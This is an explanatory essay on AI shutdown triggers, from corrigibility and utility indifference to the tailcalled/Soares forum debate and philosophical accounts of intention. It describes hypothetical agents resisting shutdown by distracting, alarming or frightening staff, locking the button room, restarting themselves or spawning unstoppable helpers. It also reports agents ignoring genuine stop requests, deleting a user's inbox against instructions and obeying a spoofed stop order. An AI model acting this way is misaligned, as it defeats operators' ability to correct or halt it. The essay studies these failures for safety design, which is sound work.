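# Can an operator's intention define when an AI system should shut down?

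## Why would an AI system's shutdown depend on what a person intends?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps with little human help, usually by giving commands to other software. The operator is the person or group entitled to stop the system. The shutdown trigger is the variable in the agent's model of the world that determines whether it should continue or shut down. Most designs tie the trigger to an outward event, such as a button press or an incoming message. A few tie it to the operator's state of mind, so that the agent should shut down when the operator wants or intends to stop it. These designs require that, whenever the agent has to act, there is a fact about whether the operator has that want or intention.

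Laws and engineering standards focus on stop buttons. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the machinery standard ISO 13850 describes an emergency stop as "initiated by a single human action". Both phrases appear in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt escalators, chemical plants, trains and now AI. But a button may not be enough when an AI system can plan around its own off switch, which is a reason to also consider what the person pressing it intends.

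### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) give the standard statement of the difficulty in *Corrigibility*, whose title is their word for a system's willingness to let its makers correct it or turn it off. They study a very small case. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes whether they pressed it. The agent then takes a second action, a2.

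The agent acts on two utility functions, which score outcomes with numbers. The normal goal, U_N, scores how well it does its work, and the shutdown goal, U_S, scores how well it shuts down. The event Press switches the agent from U_N to U_S. Soares and colleagues wanted a combined utility function that met five conditions, but they knew of none that did. The agent should shut down after a press, have no reason to prevent a press, have no reason to cause one, build helpers and successors only if those also obey shutdown, and otherwise pursue U_N.

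Giving an agent one goal, U_N, if the shutdown button is not pressed and another, U_S, if it is pressed fails because the agent can compare the two outcomes when it chooses its first action. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent is moving a hospital's patient records from an old database to a new one. Finishing the job is worth 100 points under U_N, an orderly shutdown is worth 10 under U_S, and the chance of a press is 30 per cent. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10, which is 73. Now suppose it can distract the staff, which lowers the value of the finished job by 5 points and cuts the chance of a press to 5 per cent. Its expected score rises to 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 10, or about 91, so it distracts the staff. The agent needs no survival instinct to do this, because being shut down would mean moving fewer records and getting a lower score.

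Making shutdown more attractive reverses the incentive. If an orderly shutdown is worth 150 points, the system scores 115 by leaving the button alone, but 144.5 by spending those 5 points on alarming the staff so that they press it with 90 per cent probability. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. They regard the second as potentially very dangerous too, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get somebody else to press it.

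How far actual systems behave like this is a separate question. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown still lacks important premises. An agent may have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for what people prefer, can weigh against staying switched on. Measurements on current models are mixed. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of software work, 63,000 times across seven models, and gave each model a tool for checking the sender's digital signature. Pooled across models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8 to 3.6 per cent, depending on the type of work, and the highest overall rate for any one model on one type of work was 11.7 per cent. These rates are low for an explicit order, but some agents carried on even after the check had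 confirmed that the order was genuine. A common stated reason was unfinished work, which is at least the kind of reason the 2015 model would predict.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed the best-known remedy. As Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the choices it leads to. A designer can therefore raise or lower U_S by a constant so that the agent values being stopped and not being stopped equally, without changing how it shuts down.

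One constant, fixed in advance, is not enough, because prospects change. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, to take an example from Soares and colleagues, suddenly has more to lose from a press. Their version therefore computes the adjustment afresh for each first action:

U = U_N, if there is no Press

U = U_S + f(a1), if there is a Press

f(a1) = E[U_N | not Press] − E[U_S | Press]

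E[U_N | not Press] is the score the agent expects under its normal goal given that nobody presses the button, and E[U_S | Press] is the score it expects under its shutdown goal given that somebody does. Both assume the same action a1. The first term is a bonus that makes up for the work the agent loses by stopping, and the second is a penalty that takes away what it would have gained by stopping.

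For the hospital agent in its original form, f is 100 − 10 = 90, so a press leaves it with 10 + 90 = 100 points, the same as it expects without one. If it distracts the staff, it gets 95 points whether or not they press the button. Distracting them therefore loses 5 points and gains nothing, as does alarming them. The adjustment doesn't interfere with the shutdown. It depends only on a1, which the agent has already taken when the press comes, so after a press the agent picks whatever second action U_S ranks highest. Soares and colleagues also found faults in the method, including that the agent will not accept even the smallest loss to ensure that its helpers can be stopped.

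The algebra works for any event that a designer substitutes for Press, such as the electrical signal from the button, the movement of a finger, or the operator's decision to move it. The formula has only two lines, and everything that can happen must fall under one or the other.

### From unease to signal

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, represent shutdown as a chain of causes. A person's values influence whether they request shutdown, the agent receives the request and decides whether to obey, and the system then stops or fails to stop. Their running example is a chatbot whose user may or may not value the conversation. In this example the user's values directly influence the request, whereas in a real person a good deal happens between the two.

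A shutdown may begin with a person's unease, a sense that something is off. Unease can grow into a desire to stop the system, but even a strong desire doesn't settle what the person will do. An intention does, because someone who intends to stop the system has decided to do so, and plans and acts accordingly. The person then reaches for the button and presses it, and the button sends a signal to the machine. A designer can make any of these steps the trigger for shutdown. The choice matters because each step can occur without the next. People may feel uneasy but want nothing done, want to stop the system but decide against it, or reach for the button and miss. The later steps can also occur without the earlier ones, as when a sleeve catches the button.

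The argument for making shutdown depend on a person's intention is that a button press can be prevented. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when we want it to. A button achieves this only if it always works, stays under human control and always gets a response. A capable agent could undermine the first two conditions by disabling the switch, blocking access to its power supply, or making threats and promises. Utility indifference removes the agent's motive to do such things on purpose, but gives it no motive to fix them when they happen by accident. If the agent locks the door to the button room in the course of its work, it has no reason to make even a small effort to unlock it. If the trigger were instead a person's wish to stop the agent, the agent would have to stop even with the door locked. This is roughly the appeal of tailcalled's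 2021 proposal, *Stop button*, in which the trigger is a person's wish or attempt to press the button.

Signals can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw delete messages from her inbox after she had told it to ask first. She could not stop it from her phone and, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, describes running to her computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she sent repeated commands to stop before she ended the program on the machine running it. The commands made her intention clear, so the failure occurred after she sent them.

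Someone can press a shutdown button without intending to shut the system down. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) opens with a similar case, a self-driving car that should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference by how much a press reveals about what the human wants. Its robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5 if the human knows the plan's value and stops it only when that value is −6. If the switch were instead triggered by lightning, with a one-in-two chance of striking, waiting would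 be worth 1, so the robot would do better to act at once. On this account, the robot should obey a press because it is evidence of what a person wants, and a press by a toddler alone in a driverless car is very poor evidence.

Orders can also come from the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent accepted a shutdown request from a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files that agents would read during their tasks. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 requests. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none, but it also ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on the same set of tasks. Signatures solve much of this problem without reference to intention, but a valid signature can't establish that the sender meant to send the order.

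A stop button also fails when nobody presses it. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and that some were willing to help, but none of them pressed the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. A trigger that responds only to presses cannot detect that willingness. The transit authority responded with a campaign to remind riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. Better buttons and better habits may be a cheaper fix than a machine that infers what people intend.

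Making shutdown depend on a person's desire or intention instead of a button press has drawbacks. A press happens at a definite time, can be logged, and is easy for people to agree on. In the press-triggered design from a forum post, *stop buttons and causal graphs*, the agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when the button is pressed, which looks obtuse but leaves nothing to interpret. An agent that responds to desires or intentions has to infer them from words, faces and habits, and it can get them wrong. It also needs a variable in its model that actually represents the operator's intention, a difficulty known as the pointers problem. Finally, people often want to stop a job but decide, for good reasons, to let it finish, and an agent triggered by desire would overrule that decision.

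### Unknown and indeterminate

Besides the risk of misreading a person's intention, there may be another problem, which is that the intention is indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles what it is. An indeterminate answer is different from an unknown one. If everyone on a street was asleep at three o'clock last night, perhaps nobody will ever find out whether it rained there, but either it did or it did not. Now suppose that someone walks down the same street at noon through a very fine mist, which dampens their sleeves without falling in visible drops. They could measure every droplet and still not have an answer to whether it is raining, because the mist is a borderline case and the word "rain" has no exact boundary at that point.

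An agent can use probabilities to handle what it does not know. If it is 70 per cent sure that the operator intends to stop it, it can weight the two outcomes accordingly, much as the expectations in the indifference formula do. But if there were no fact about what the operator intends, it would be much less clear what the 70 per cent measured.

### Mara and the hospital records

In this example, an operator called Mara supervises the agent that is moving hospital records, and she has a stop button at her desk. At 14:00 she is uneasy about how the work is going. At 14:05 she says she will stop the agent if she sees one more bad entry. At 14:10 she sees a doubtful entry and reaches for the button, but draws back. At 14:15 she presses it.

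Different triggers would stop the agent at different times.

| Trigger | When it comes on |
|---|---|
| Unease | 14:00 |
| Desire to stop | Some time between 14:00 and 14:15 |
| Intention to stop | 14:15 at the latest, with a case for 14:05 or 14:10 |
| Attempt to press | 14:15, or 14:10 if the reach counts |
| Button press | 14:15 |
| Signal | Just after 14:15, if the button works |

Some of the doubt in the table is ordinary ignorance. From 14:02 onwards, Mara may have badly wanted to stop the agent and told nobody, but she could have said so if asked. Her reach at 14:10 is harder to interpret. She may have decided to stop the agent and then changed her mind, in which case the intention existed for a second or two and a sufficiently good observer could have detected it. Or her hand may have moved before she had decided anything, in which case neither a brain scan nor her honest answer would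 show that she intended to stop the agent or that she didn't.

The agent is still copying records. If the trigger came on at 14:10 and stayed on, the agent kept copying for five minutes after it should have stopped. If the trigger was off, stopping at 14:10 would have left the hospital's records split between two databases, even though the operator had not decided to stop the agent.

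## How can a person's wish to stop the system be written into its goals?

A designer who wants an agent to stop when its operator wants it to must ensure that the agent has a reason to act on that wish and no reason to change it. *Stop button*, an informal post by the forum user tailcalled, proposes a single formula meant to do both. Tailcalled presents it as a good start, not a full solution. The long argument in the comments matters as much as the formula because it produced a version in which the agent's goal depends on how strongly a person wants to stop the agent.

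### A goal in two halves

The formula uses two quantities. B is the outcome in which somebody or something presses the button and the agent shuts down, within a reasonable time such as a minute. V is the agent's original goal, which may be unsafe, and corresponds to U_N in the first section. tailcalled evaluates each quantity in a different imagined world. B_s is the value B would have if a human tried to press the button, and V_f is the value V would have if no human tried. The agent's utility is their sum:

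U = B_s + V_f

The subscripts stand for counterfactual interventions. An intervention sets a variable in a causal model to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and computes what follows. tailcalled pictures the agent's model as a program that simulates the world. To find B_s, the agent runs the program while constantly resetting the variable "a human tries to press the button" to true. To find V_f, it does the same but resets the variable to false. The agent's actions can't alter the variable in either run, because the reset overwrites any change.

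Suppose again that the hospital agent's job is worth 100 points when finished, and that a successful stop is also worth 100. If Mara tries to press the button, she gets there in time nine times out of ten. An agent that gets on with its work therefore has a B_s of 90 and a V_f of 100, for a total of 190. Distracting the staff still loses it 5 points of work but now gains it nothing, because the staff try to press the button in the first world regardless and would never have tried in the second. The total falls to 185, as it does if the agent alarms the staff. Locking the door of the button room might prevent a few interruptions and raise V_f to 102, but it cuts B_s to zero, so the total is 102. If the agent presses its own button at the start, B_s rises to 100, but V_f falls to zero because no records get moved, and the total is 100.

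The agent exists in only one world, so it needs a policy (a plan for everything it might observe) that does well in both imagined worlds. Under such a policy, the agent keeps copying records while nobody tries to stop it, leaves the button within reach, and shuts down when somebody does try. tailcalled describes the resulting agent as permanently 50 per cent unsure whether it should stop or continue. The agent treats people's wishes as its source of information about which to do, and as something it cannot influence.

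The post scores a series of scenarios in this way. Four of them show what the formula rewards and what it misses.

| Scenario in *Stop button* | B_s | V_f |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly AI works well, and people then decide to stop it and use the button | High | High |
| A friendly AI works so well that people destroy the button | Low | High |
| An unfriendly AI turns people into paperclips before they can stop it | Low | High |
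| An unfriendly AI stops when told to, but its drones carry on and kill everyone | High | High |

V_f is high in the first row even though people stopped the AI, because V_f measures how the work would have gone if nobody had tried to stop it. The AI therefore loses nothing by letting them press the button. In the second row the AI scores badly although it did nothing wrong. It could have scored better by persuading people to keep the button, which utility indifference gives an agent no reason to do. The formula fails in the fourth row because it gives a catastrophe the highest possible score.

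### Trying, wanting and intending

The formula is about a human who *tries* to press the button, but in the next paragraph tailcalled restates it as a rule about humans *wanting* to press it. The explanation of the counterfactuals requires a variable for "human wants to press the button", and the technical notes refer to replacing "what people intend to do". tailcalled treats trying, wanting and intending as the same thing. The difference hardly matters when a person wants to press the button, decides to, and does so, but it determines whether the agent should stop at 14:10, when Mara's hand is halfway to the button.

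Whichever word the designer picks, the agent's model must contain a matching variable that the designer can change without changing the rest. tailcalled suggests building two models, one of physical events and one of what people do, that connect only through the human body. The physical model supplies what the body sees and hears, and the person model determines how the body moves. The designer could then swap in a person who wants to stop the agent. In training, the agent would run each scenario twice, once with a person who wants to press and once with people who don't, and would learn to improve B in the first and V in the second.

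The substitute person has to behave as real people do. If the simulated attempts to press the button are too uniform, tailcalled warns, the agent might let a real operator press it only if they act in some specific and unnatural way. One commenter said the proposal is progress only if "the human wants to press the button" is easier to specify than other facts about what a human wants, which the commenter found plausible but unclear.

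Another commenter could not follow the description well enough to build even a toy version. In reply, tailcalled sketched one in a gridworld, a simulated board on which agents move between squares. The human there is a program that pursues a numerical reward, and the designer makes the reward for pressing the button either positive or negative. This leaves no doubt about what the human wants, but only because the designer specified it numerically.

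### Drawbacks the author admits

An agent with this goal has good reason to watch people closely. Mara might trip on the way to the button, and each such failure lowers B_s. If the hospital agent puts one point's worth of effort into cameras and presses the button for her as soon as it is sure she wants it pressed, B_s might rise from 90 to 99 while V_f falls from 100 to 99, raising the total from 190 to 198. tailcalled expects an "elaborate system" of this kind and doesn't consider it a terrible problem. An operator might disagree, since the agent would treat even a frown at the screen as evidence about whether to shut down.

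Delegation is a more serious weakness. B requires this agent to stop but does not cover other programs it has started, so the agent has no reason to connect them to the button. It even has a slight reason to start them, because a falling object might hit the button in the world where nobody tries to press it, and a second program would keep the work going. In the comments, tailcalled concedes that the agent could use a still simpler trick, arranging to restart after shutdown so that it collects the full value of B and then pursues V without restraint. tailcalled suggests fixing this with a measure of the agent's total impact on the world, but the post does not supply one.

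The agent would also try to keep people alive, because a dead person can't reveal a wish to press the button. This is welcome up to a point, but tailcalled notes that in the worst case the agent might keep people alive in conditions worse than death. The agent also has no incentive to behave better to avoid being stopped, because it assumes that its conduct has no effect on whether people want to stop it. So if the designer wants it to please people, V has to include that aim.

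Finally, the formula doesn't specify whose wish counts. A strict reading of "no human tries" gives every person on Earth a veto. tailcalled considers limiting it to one person, or to people nearby, and asks what happens when nobody is nearby. Naming Mara as the operator would settle this, but an operator can also be a team whose members disagree.

### Frightening people to learn what they want

tailcalled's main critic in the comments used the name So8res. This was Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, who had become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2015. He began with an agent on two successive days. On Monday its work is going badly and it considers frightening people into shutting it down. It decides not to, because only a wish set by intervention counts, and a wish it caused itself does not. On Tuesday it does something terrible and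 people really do want to stop it. By the same reasoning it could lock them out, since their wish again has an ordinary cause. Soares couldn't see why the agent would disregard the wish on Monday and respect it on Tuesday.

tailcalled's answer relies on the training. The designer applies the interventions to scenarios that already contain whatever the agent has done, including any provocation. If people are already trying to press the button, an intervention that makes them try changes nothing. An agent that locks them out therefore scores badly on B, whatever made them want to stop it.

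Soares then asked what such an agent would believe about the world. It might believe that a coin toss, made before it started work, had fixed what people would do. On heads they will try to stop it whatever happens, and on tails they never will. Only one half of its goal then matters, and it must prepare for both until it knows which. The agent would have no motive to change anyone's mind, but it would have a motive to frighten people, because their reaction would quickly show how the coin landed. Suppose the hospital agent starts deleting patients' files in full view of the staff. If they run for the button, the coin came up heads and the agent should stop. If they carry on with their work, it came up tails and the agent can ignore the button.

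tailcalled agreed that the agent would want to know which half applied, but not that scaring people would tell it. In training, people's attempts never depend on what the agent does, so it would never learn to see threats as a way of producing them. People who can reach a button will also press it if they want to, without any prompting, whereas frightened people might hide their wish until it was safe to act. Soares replied that an intelligent agent would not learn so narrow a lesson. Everything else it knew would imply that people react to threats, and it would conclude that something strange was holding their wishes fixed. Once it left training and saw people react normally, its training would no longer guarantee how it behaved.

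Neither side tested any of this on a working system. During the exchange, tailcalled acknowledged that the post's definition had not specified *when* the human tries to stop the system. tailcalled proposed that B_s cover every course of events in which somebody tries at some point, and V_f only those in which nobody ever does.

### A threshold for desire

After several rounds of discussion, Soares restated the idea in his own terms. The agent is certain that people's desire to shut it down rises and falls over time, and that nothing it does affects this desire. Its utility is B if the desire ever exceeds a fixed threshold, and V if it never does. Soares said that he couldn't break this version in thirty seconds, which he counted as progress. He still disliked the agent's false belief, because people could win money from the agent by betting on whether they would want to stop it once it acted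 frighteningly. In an example from tailcalled, somebody bets the agent $100,000 that it can't do something very unsafe without being shut down, and the agent expects to win easily.

tailcalled rejected the restatement for a different reason. If the level of desire keeps varying at random for long enough, it is almost sure to pass the threshold at some point. The word "ever" makes that future moment count now, so the agent should press its button at once. Suppose the chance of passing the threshold is one in a thousand on each day, independently of the other days. The chance that it happens at least once in n days is

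1 − 0.999^n

which comes to about 31 per cent after a year and 97 per cent after ten. An agent with decades of work ahead would be nearly certain that B was its real goal.

The objection is weaker for a job that ends. If Mara's agent will finish in an afternoon, and only her desire during that afternoon counts, the chance of passing the threshold can stay small. It can also stay small for a system that runs indefinitely, if people become steadily less likely to want to stop it. If the daily chance starts at 10 per cent and halves every day, the chance of ever passing the threshold is at most 20 per cent. tailcalled explored a different remedy, rewarding the agent for its situation at each moment instead of for a whole course of events, but the agent might then ignore someone's earlier attempt to press the button.

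The threshold also introduces vagueness. Suppose Mara's desire to stop the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3 at 14:00, 0.55 at 14:05, 0.75 at 14:10 and 0.95 at 14:15. A threshold of 0.5 stops the agent at 14:05, 0.7 at 14:10 and 0.9 at 14:15. All three are reasonable readings of "she wants to stop it", and nothing about Mara makes one of them correct. But the formula needs an exact number, because the agent's whole goal changes from V to B when her desire passes it. Passing the threshold for a single moment is enough, so drawing back her hand at 14:10 would not undo an earlier crossing.

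Choosing a number by decree would give the agent a definite rule, but the rule assumes that Mara's desire has an exact level, which is also doubtful. She can say that she wanted to stop the agent more at 14:10 than at 14:00, but it is hard to see what would make the level at 14:10 exactly 0.69 and not 0.71. Even if a brain scan produced a figure with two decimal places, the designer would still have to decide which feature of the scan to call desire.

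The threshold for desire is different from the degree of certainty that an agent needs before it acts. One commenter pointed out that if V is worth much more than B, an agent that sees what looks like a press has a lot to lose by stopping in error. If a completed job is worth four times as much as a successful stop, and the agent began with even odds and must choose now, it should stop only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that it is in the world where people want it to stop. The commenter thought this would give the agent an incentive to disable anything that could stop it before it was sure, and tailcalled agreed that the designer would have to balance the two values against the losses from each kind of error. Better evidence can make the agent more than 80 per cent sure if there is a fact to discover, but it can't settle whether a desire of 0.69 should count as wanting to stop.

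The original sum, B_s + V_f, seems to avoid the difficulty because its interventions can use only clear cases, in which people either plainly try to stop the agent or plainly don't. In a December 2021 follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled admitted that "humans want to stop the AI" had been undefined, since a person can want this in many ways and at many times. The remedy was to choose one collection of ways of wanting to stop the agent and another of ways of not wanting to, and to average over each. Somebody then has to decide which collection includes a person who reaches for the button and draws back. If neither does, the agent has had no training for that case, and what it does at 14:10 will depend on how it generalises.

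In the follow-up, tailcalled makes this choice by counting any indication that somebody wants to stop the agent as enough, even if the person then changes their mind. tailcalled thinks this is probably fine for a stop button under some conditions. It suits a system that people can stop and restart without much loss. In the hospital case, the system could halt at 14:05, or even at Mara's first uneasy glance at 14:00, and leave patients' records in two databases.

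A quick stop also helps, in tailcalled's view, because it gives the agent little time to notice that people are reacting to it. The follow-up illustrates the danger with an agent that plans food for a meetup. In training, people ask for a randomly chosen dish at random moments, and the agent earns its reward by providing that dish. At a real meetup, they object just after it suggests something they consider unethical. After this happens a few times, the agent may infer that their words are responses to its suggestions and not evidence of the hidden preference it serves, and then it has no reason to heed them. tailcalled credits Soares with the argument and accepts it for tasks that need continual feedback. Mara's warning at 14:05 that she will stop the agent after one more bad entry is feedback of this sort, so a stop button may be less safe from the problem than tailcalled hoped.

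### Intervening on the button instead

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a design that uses similar counterfactuals but no variable for anyone's state of mind. Their agent contains two subagents, each with a veto over every action. The first pursues the normal goal and plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed. The second pursues the shutdown goal and plans as if somebody will certainly press it. If they can't agree, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

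Each subagent is sure it knows whether the button will be pressed, so it is willing to bet all its influence on the result. The first promises to hand over control if somebody presses the button, the second promises to do so if nobody does, and neither expects to have to keep its promise. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right takes charge. Before that, each can veto anything that is worse for its goal than the default. The second would therefore block the construction of a helper that pursued the normal goal and resisted shutdown, which is one of the cases that defeated ordinary utility indifference. Because both treat the button as having no causes, neither sees any benefit in influencing the person who might press it. To let people press the button at any time, Wentworth and Lorell would add one subagent for each moment at which the first press could come.

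The counterfactuals do the essential work here, and bargaining alone isn't enough. A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem*, examined a version without them. Nash bargaining is a standard rule for compromise that picks the option with the highest product of the two parties' utilities. A.H. ensured obedience by making the shutdown utility zero whenever the agent ignored a press, so that the product was zero too. But if p is the chance of a press, the agent's expected score is

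p × (product after a press) + (1 − p) × (product without one)

Unless the two products are equal, the agent gains by raising or lowering p, even if doing so makes its work somewhat worse. Wentworth replied to A.H. that the interventions were the main thing missing, because they remove the agent's motive to manipulate the button.

Wentworth and Lorell's agent would stop for Mara when she presses the button at 14:15, and her desire at 14:10 would make no difference. The designer no longer has to set the threshold, but the design loses what made a mental trigger attractive. Wentworth and Lorell say that their agent would not actively maintain the button or protect the operators, and would not particularly care if its work happened to kill them. *stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a similar indifference in its own press-triggered agent, which would not bother to avoid standing on a button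 left on the floor. False beliefs are a weakness in this design as well. A commenter noted that an agent that treats the button as unconnected to the human hand will lose money to anyone who knows better.

Both proposals belong to an older line of work. Commenters on *Stop button* compared it with Jessica Taylor's earlier work on causal versions of utility indifference, and tom4everitt, a DeepMind research scientist who co-wrote *Human Control*, made the same comparison for Wentworth and Lorell's design. tailcalled said that *Stop button* differs from most of that work in that it intervenes on human behaviour or wishes rather than on the AI's own values or physical events.

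*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for converting any goal into one that makes the system accept correction. This avoids a limitation of *The Off-Switch Game*, whose robot defers to people only because it already aims at what they want. Thorstad replaces the button with a broader outward event, a shutdown request, which a person may make by pressing a button or in some other way. His agent must obey requests in specified circumstances and must not try to prevent them, but it may encourage them. If an agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe, Thorstad sees no reason to forbid it from prompting people to shut it down.

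## Is intending to stop a system more than wanting to, and can one half intend it?

A trigger based on desire needs a threshold, because desires vary in strength. Intention looks like a better candidate, because Mara can usually answer yes or no when asked whether she has decided to stop the agent. Desires can also conflict in ways that intentions should not. Mara can reasonably want to stop the agent and also want it to finish the job, but she would be muddled if she intended both.

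The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), however, begins with three uses of the word: an intention for the future, the intention with which somebody acts, and doing something intentionally. Mara might intend at 14:05 to stop the agent later, reach out at 14:10 with the intention of pressing the button, and stop the agent intentionally at 14:15. A trigger that has to work before anybody presses a button, or when nobody can, depends mainly on intention for the future. The American philosopher Donald Davidson left that use out of his first theory.

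### Four accounts of intending

Davidson's theory, published in 1963, explained intention through beliefs and desires alone. He argued that when people act with an intention, they want to do something of a certain kind and believe that their action is of that kind. Mara wants to protect patients' records and believes that pressing the button will protect them, so she presses it with the intention of protecting them. The theory is appealing because beliefs and desires already explain much of what people do, and if they also explain intention, there is no need to assume a separate mental state.

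But people can intend to do something before they take any step towards it. Someone may intend to review a book they haven't opened yet, so there is no action for a desire and a belief to explain. Davidson accepted this, and by 1978 he identified intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. But people can choose between two options they think equally good, and they can judge one thing best and do another, like a smoker who concludes that she ought to quit and decides to keep smoking. Some philosophers, including Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, have since returned to explaining intention in terms of desire and belief.

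Michael Bratman (1987) treats intention as a distinct kind of commitment. An intention controls what people do when the time comes. Until then, they tend not to reconsider it, and they plan around it. Suppose Mara decides to stop the agent at 14:30. She will tell the wards to keep using the old database, and she won't promise her director a finished transfer by 15:00. A strong desire to stop the agent would commit her to neither. Bratman argues that people need intentions because their time and knowledge are limited. Intentions let them settle a question while they can still think clearly about it, carry out projects that take months, and make arrangements with others. According to *Disjunctivism about Intending* (Levy 2021), most philosophers now regard intention as a plan-like state of this sort.

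On Bratman's account, Mara's decision to stop the agent settles whether to stop it, at least until something gives her cause to reopen the question. Her intention doesn't simply add weight to one side. If deciding to stop the agent were itself a further reason to stop it, she could turn a bad decision into a good one just by making it. Settling the question is what most clearly separates intending from wanting, and it suggests that a designer should check whether Mara is still asking herself if she should stop the agent or has moved on to how and when.

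Other philosophers, including J. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, think that intending to do something involves believing one will do it. People usually express an intention by saying "I'm going to stop it", which sounds like a statement about the future, and it is odd to say "I intend to stop it, but I might not". Belief would also explain why others can plan around somebody's intentions. In the lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) points out that Bratman's account doesn't obviously explain this if people can intend things without believing they will do them. For Velleman, an intention is an expectation that tends to make itself true because the person wants it to come true. Setiya describes it as a belief about what one is doing, or going to do, that can itself guide action.

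The main objection is that people seem to intend things without being sure of them. In Davidson's example, a man tries to make ten carbon copies as he writes, and may be making them intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding. Setiya describes a patient recovering from paralysis who clenches a fist behind their back, under anaesthetic, without believing that the hand has closed. He suggests that forming an intention may only make people more confident than they would otherwise be.

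Elizabeth Anscombe and, more recently, Michael Thompson explain intention through action instead of a state of mind. Anscombe denied that there is a sharp line between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it". Thompson holds that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, though they may have made so little progress that it would sound odd to say so. An action can be under way even if it is never finished, as when a man is crossing the road and a car hits him at his first step. Thompson's best argument is that people explain actions by larger actions as readily as by intentions. "She is reaching across the desk because she is stopping the agent" means much the same as "She is reaching across the desk because she intends to stop the agent", as one would expect if intending were a stage of acting. However, buying flour and eggs for a cake seems different from starting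 to bake it, and someone can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow without taking any steps until then.

### Mara's afternoon under each account

These accounts can imply different answers about Mara's intention even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose at 14:00 she is uneasy and has done nothing about it. At 14:10, with her hand halfway to the button, she wants to stop the agent and believes pressing the button would do so. She hasn't finished making up her mind, and she has no expectation about whether she will press it.

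| Account | 14:00 | 14:05 | 14:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire and belief (early Davidson) | No, because she has not acted | No, because she has only spoken | Yes, because a desire and a belief explain her reach |
| Plan (Bratman) | No | Only on a condition | No, because she is still deciding |
| Belief (Velleman, Setiya) | No | Only on a condition | No, because she does not expect to press |
| Action under way (Anscombe, Thompson) | No | Unclear | Yes, if reaching is a stage of stopping the agent |

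The answers for 14:00 agree only because the table uses Davidson's early theory. If an intention were a desire paired with a belief, even before any action, Mara might already intend to stop the agent at 14:00, as long as her unease included a wish to stop it. A defender of this view could require the desire to be strong enough to guide what she does, but then the designer again needs a threshold for desire. At 14:05 she has committed to stopping the agent if she sees another bad entry, and it is hard to say which action, if any, is already under way.

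The disagreement at 14:10 is more serious. A complete record of Mara's thoughts and movements would not resolve it, because the accounts differ over which of those thoughts and movements amount to an intention. One account may still be right and the others mistaken. Or the ordinary word "intend" may be loose enough to cover several different states, in which case nothing about Mara settles whether she intends to stop the agent. Without waiting for philosophers to agree, a designer can state what the trigger requires, for instance that the operator has closed the question of whether to stop the agent and is planning accordingly. That requirement would be sensible, since other people rely on this kind of commitment, but it would be the designer's choice and might not match what Mara means by "intend".

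The choice of account also matters when the operator can't reach the button, which is the case that made a mental trigger attractive. Suppose the agent has locked the door to the button room, and Mara knows she has no other way to stop it. Davidson later held that nobody can intend to do what they believe is impossible. Bratman thinks such an intention would be irrational, and on the belief accounts Mara would have to believe that she was going to succeed. So if she is rational, she gives up her intention to stop the agent when she realizes she can't, although she still wants to stop it just as much. A trigger that required an intention to stop would then fail when the operator most needed it. The designer could solve this by also counting an intention to try, or a settled wish to stop the agent if there were a way.

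Levy himself argues that someone who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing in an attempt to do it, and that these two cases share no state of intention. If he is right, Mara pressing a working button and Mara pulling at a locked door don't share a state that the trigger could detect. The designer would have to list the successful and failed cases separately.

### Two plans for one end

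So far each answer has been yes, no or unclear. Perhaps Mara can also partly intend to stop the agent, though it sounds wrong to say that she "somewhat intends" to. McGinn, in *Degrees of Intention*, asks what it would mean to decide weakly to go swimming, and suspects that intention by its nature has no degrees. But McGinn is also tempted by the opposite view, because the beliefs and desires behind an intention come in degrees.

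The best-known argument for partial intentions comes from Richard Holton's 2008 paper *Partial Belief, Partial Intention*. Archer quotes its main example at length in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*. Your library books are so overdue that you will lose your borrowing rights unless you return or renew them today. It would be best to drop them off on your way home from a seminar, but your head will be full of ideas and you will probably cycle straight home. You could renew them online, but the password is at home and you would need your laptop. So you take both the books and the laptop to the seminar.

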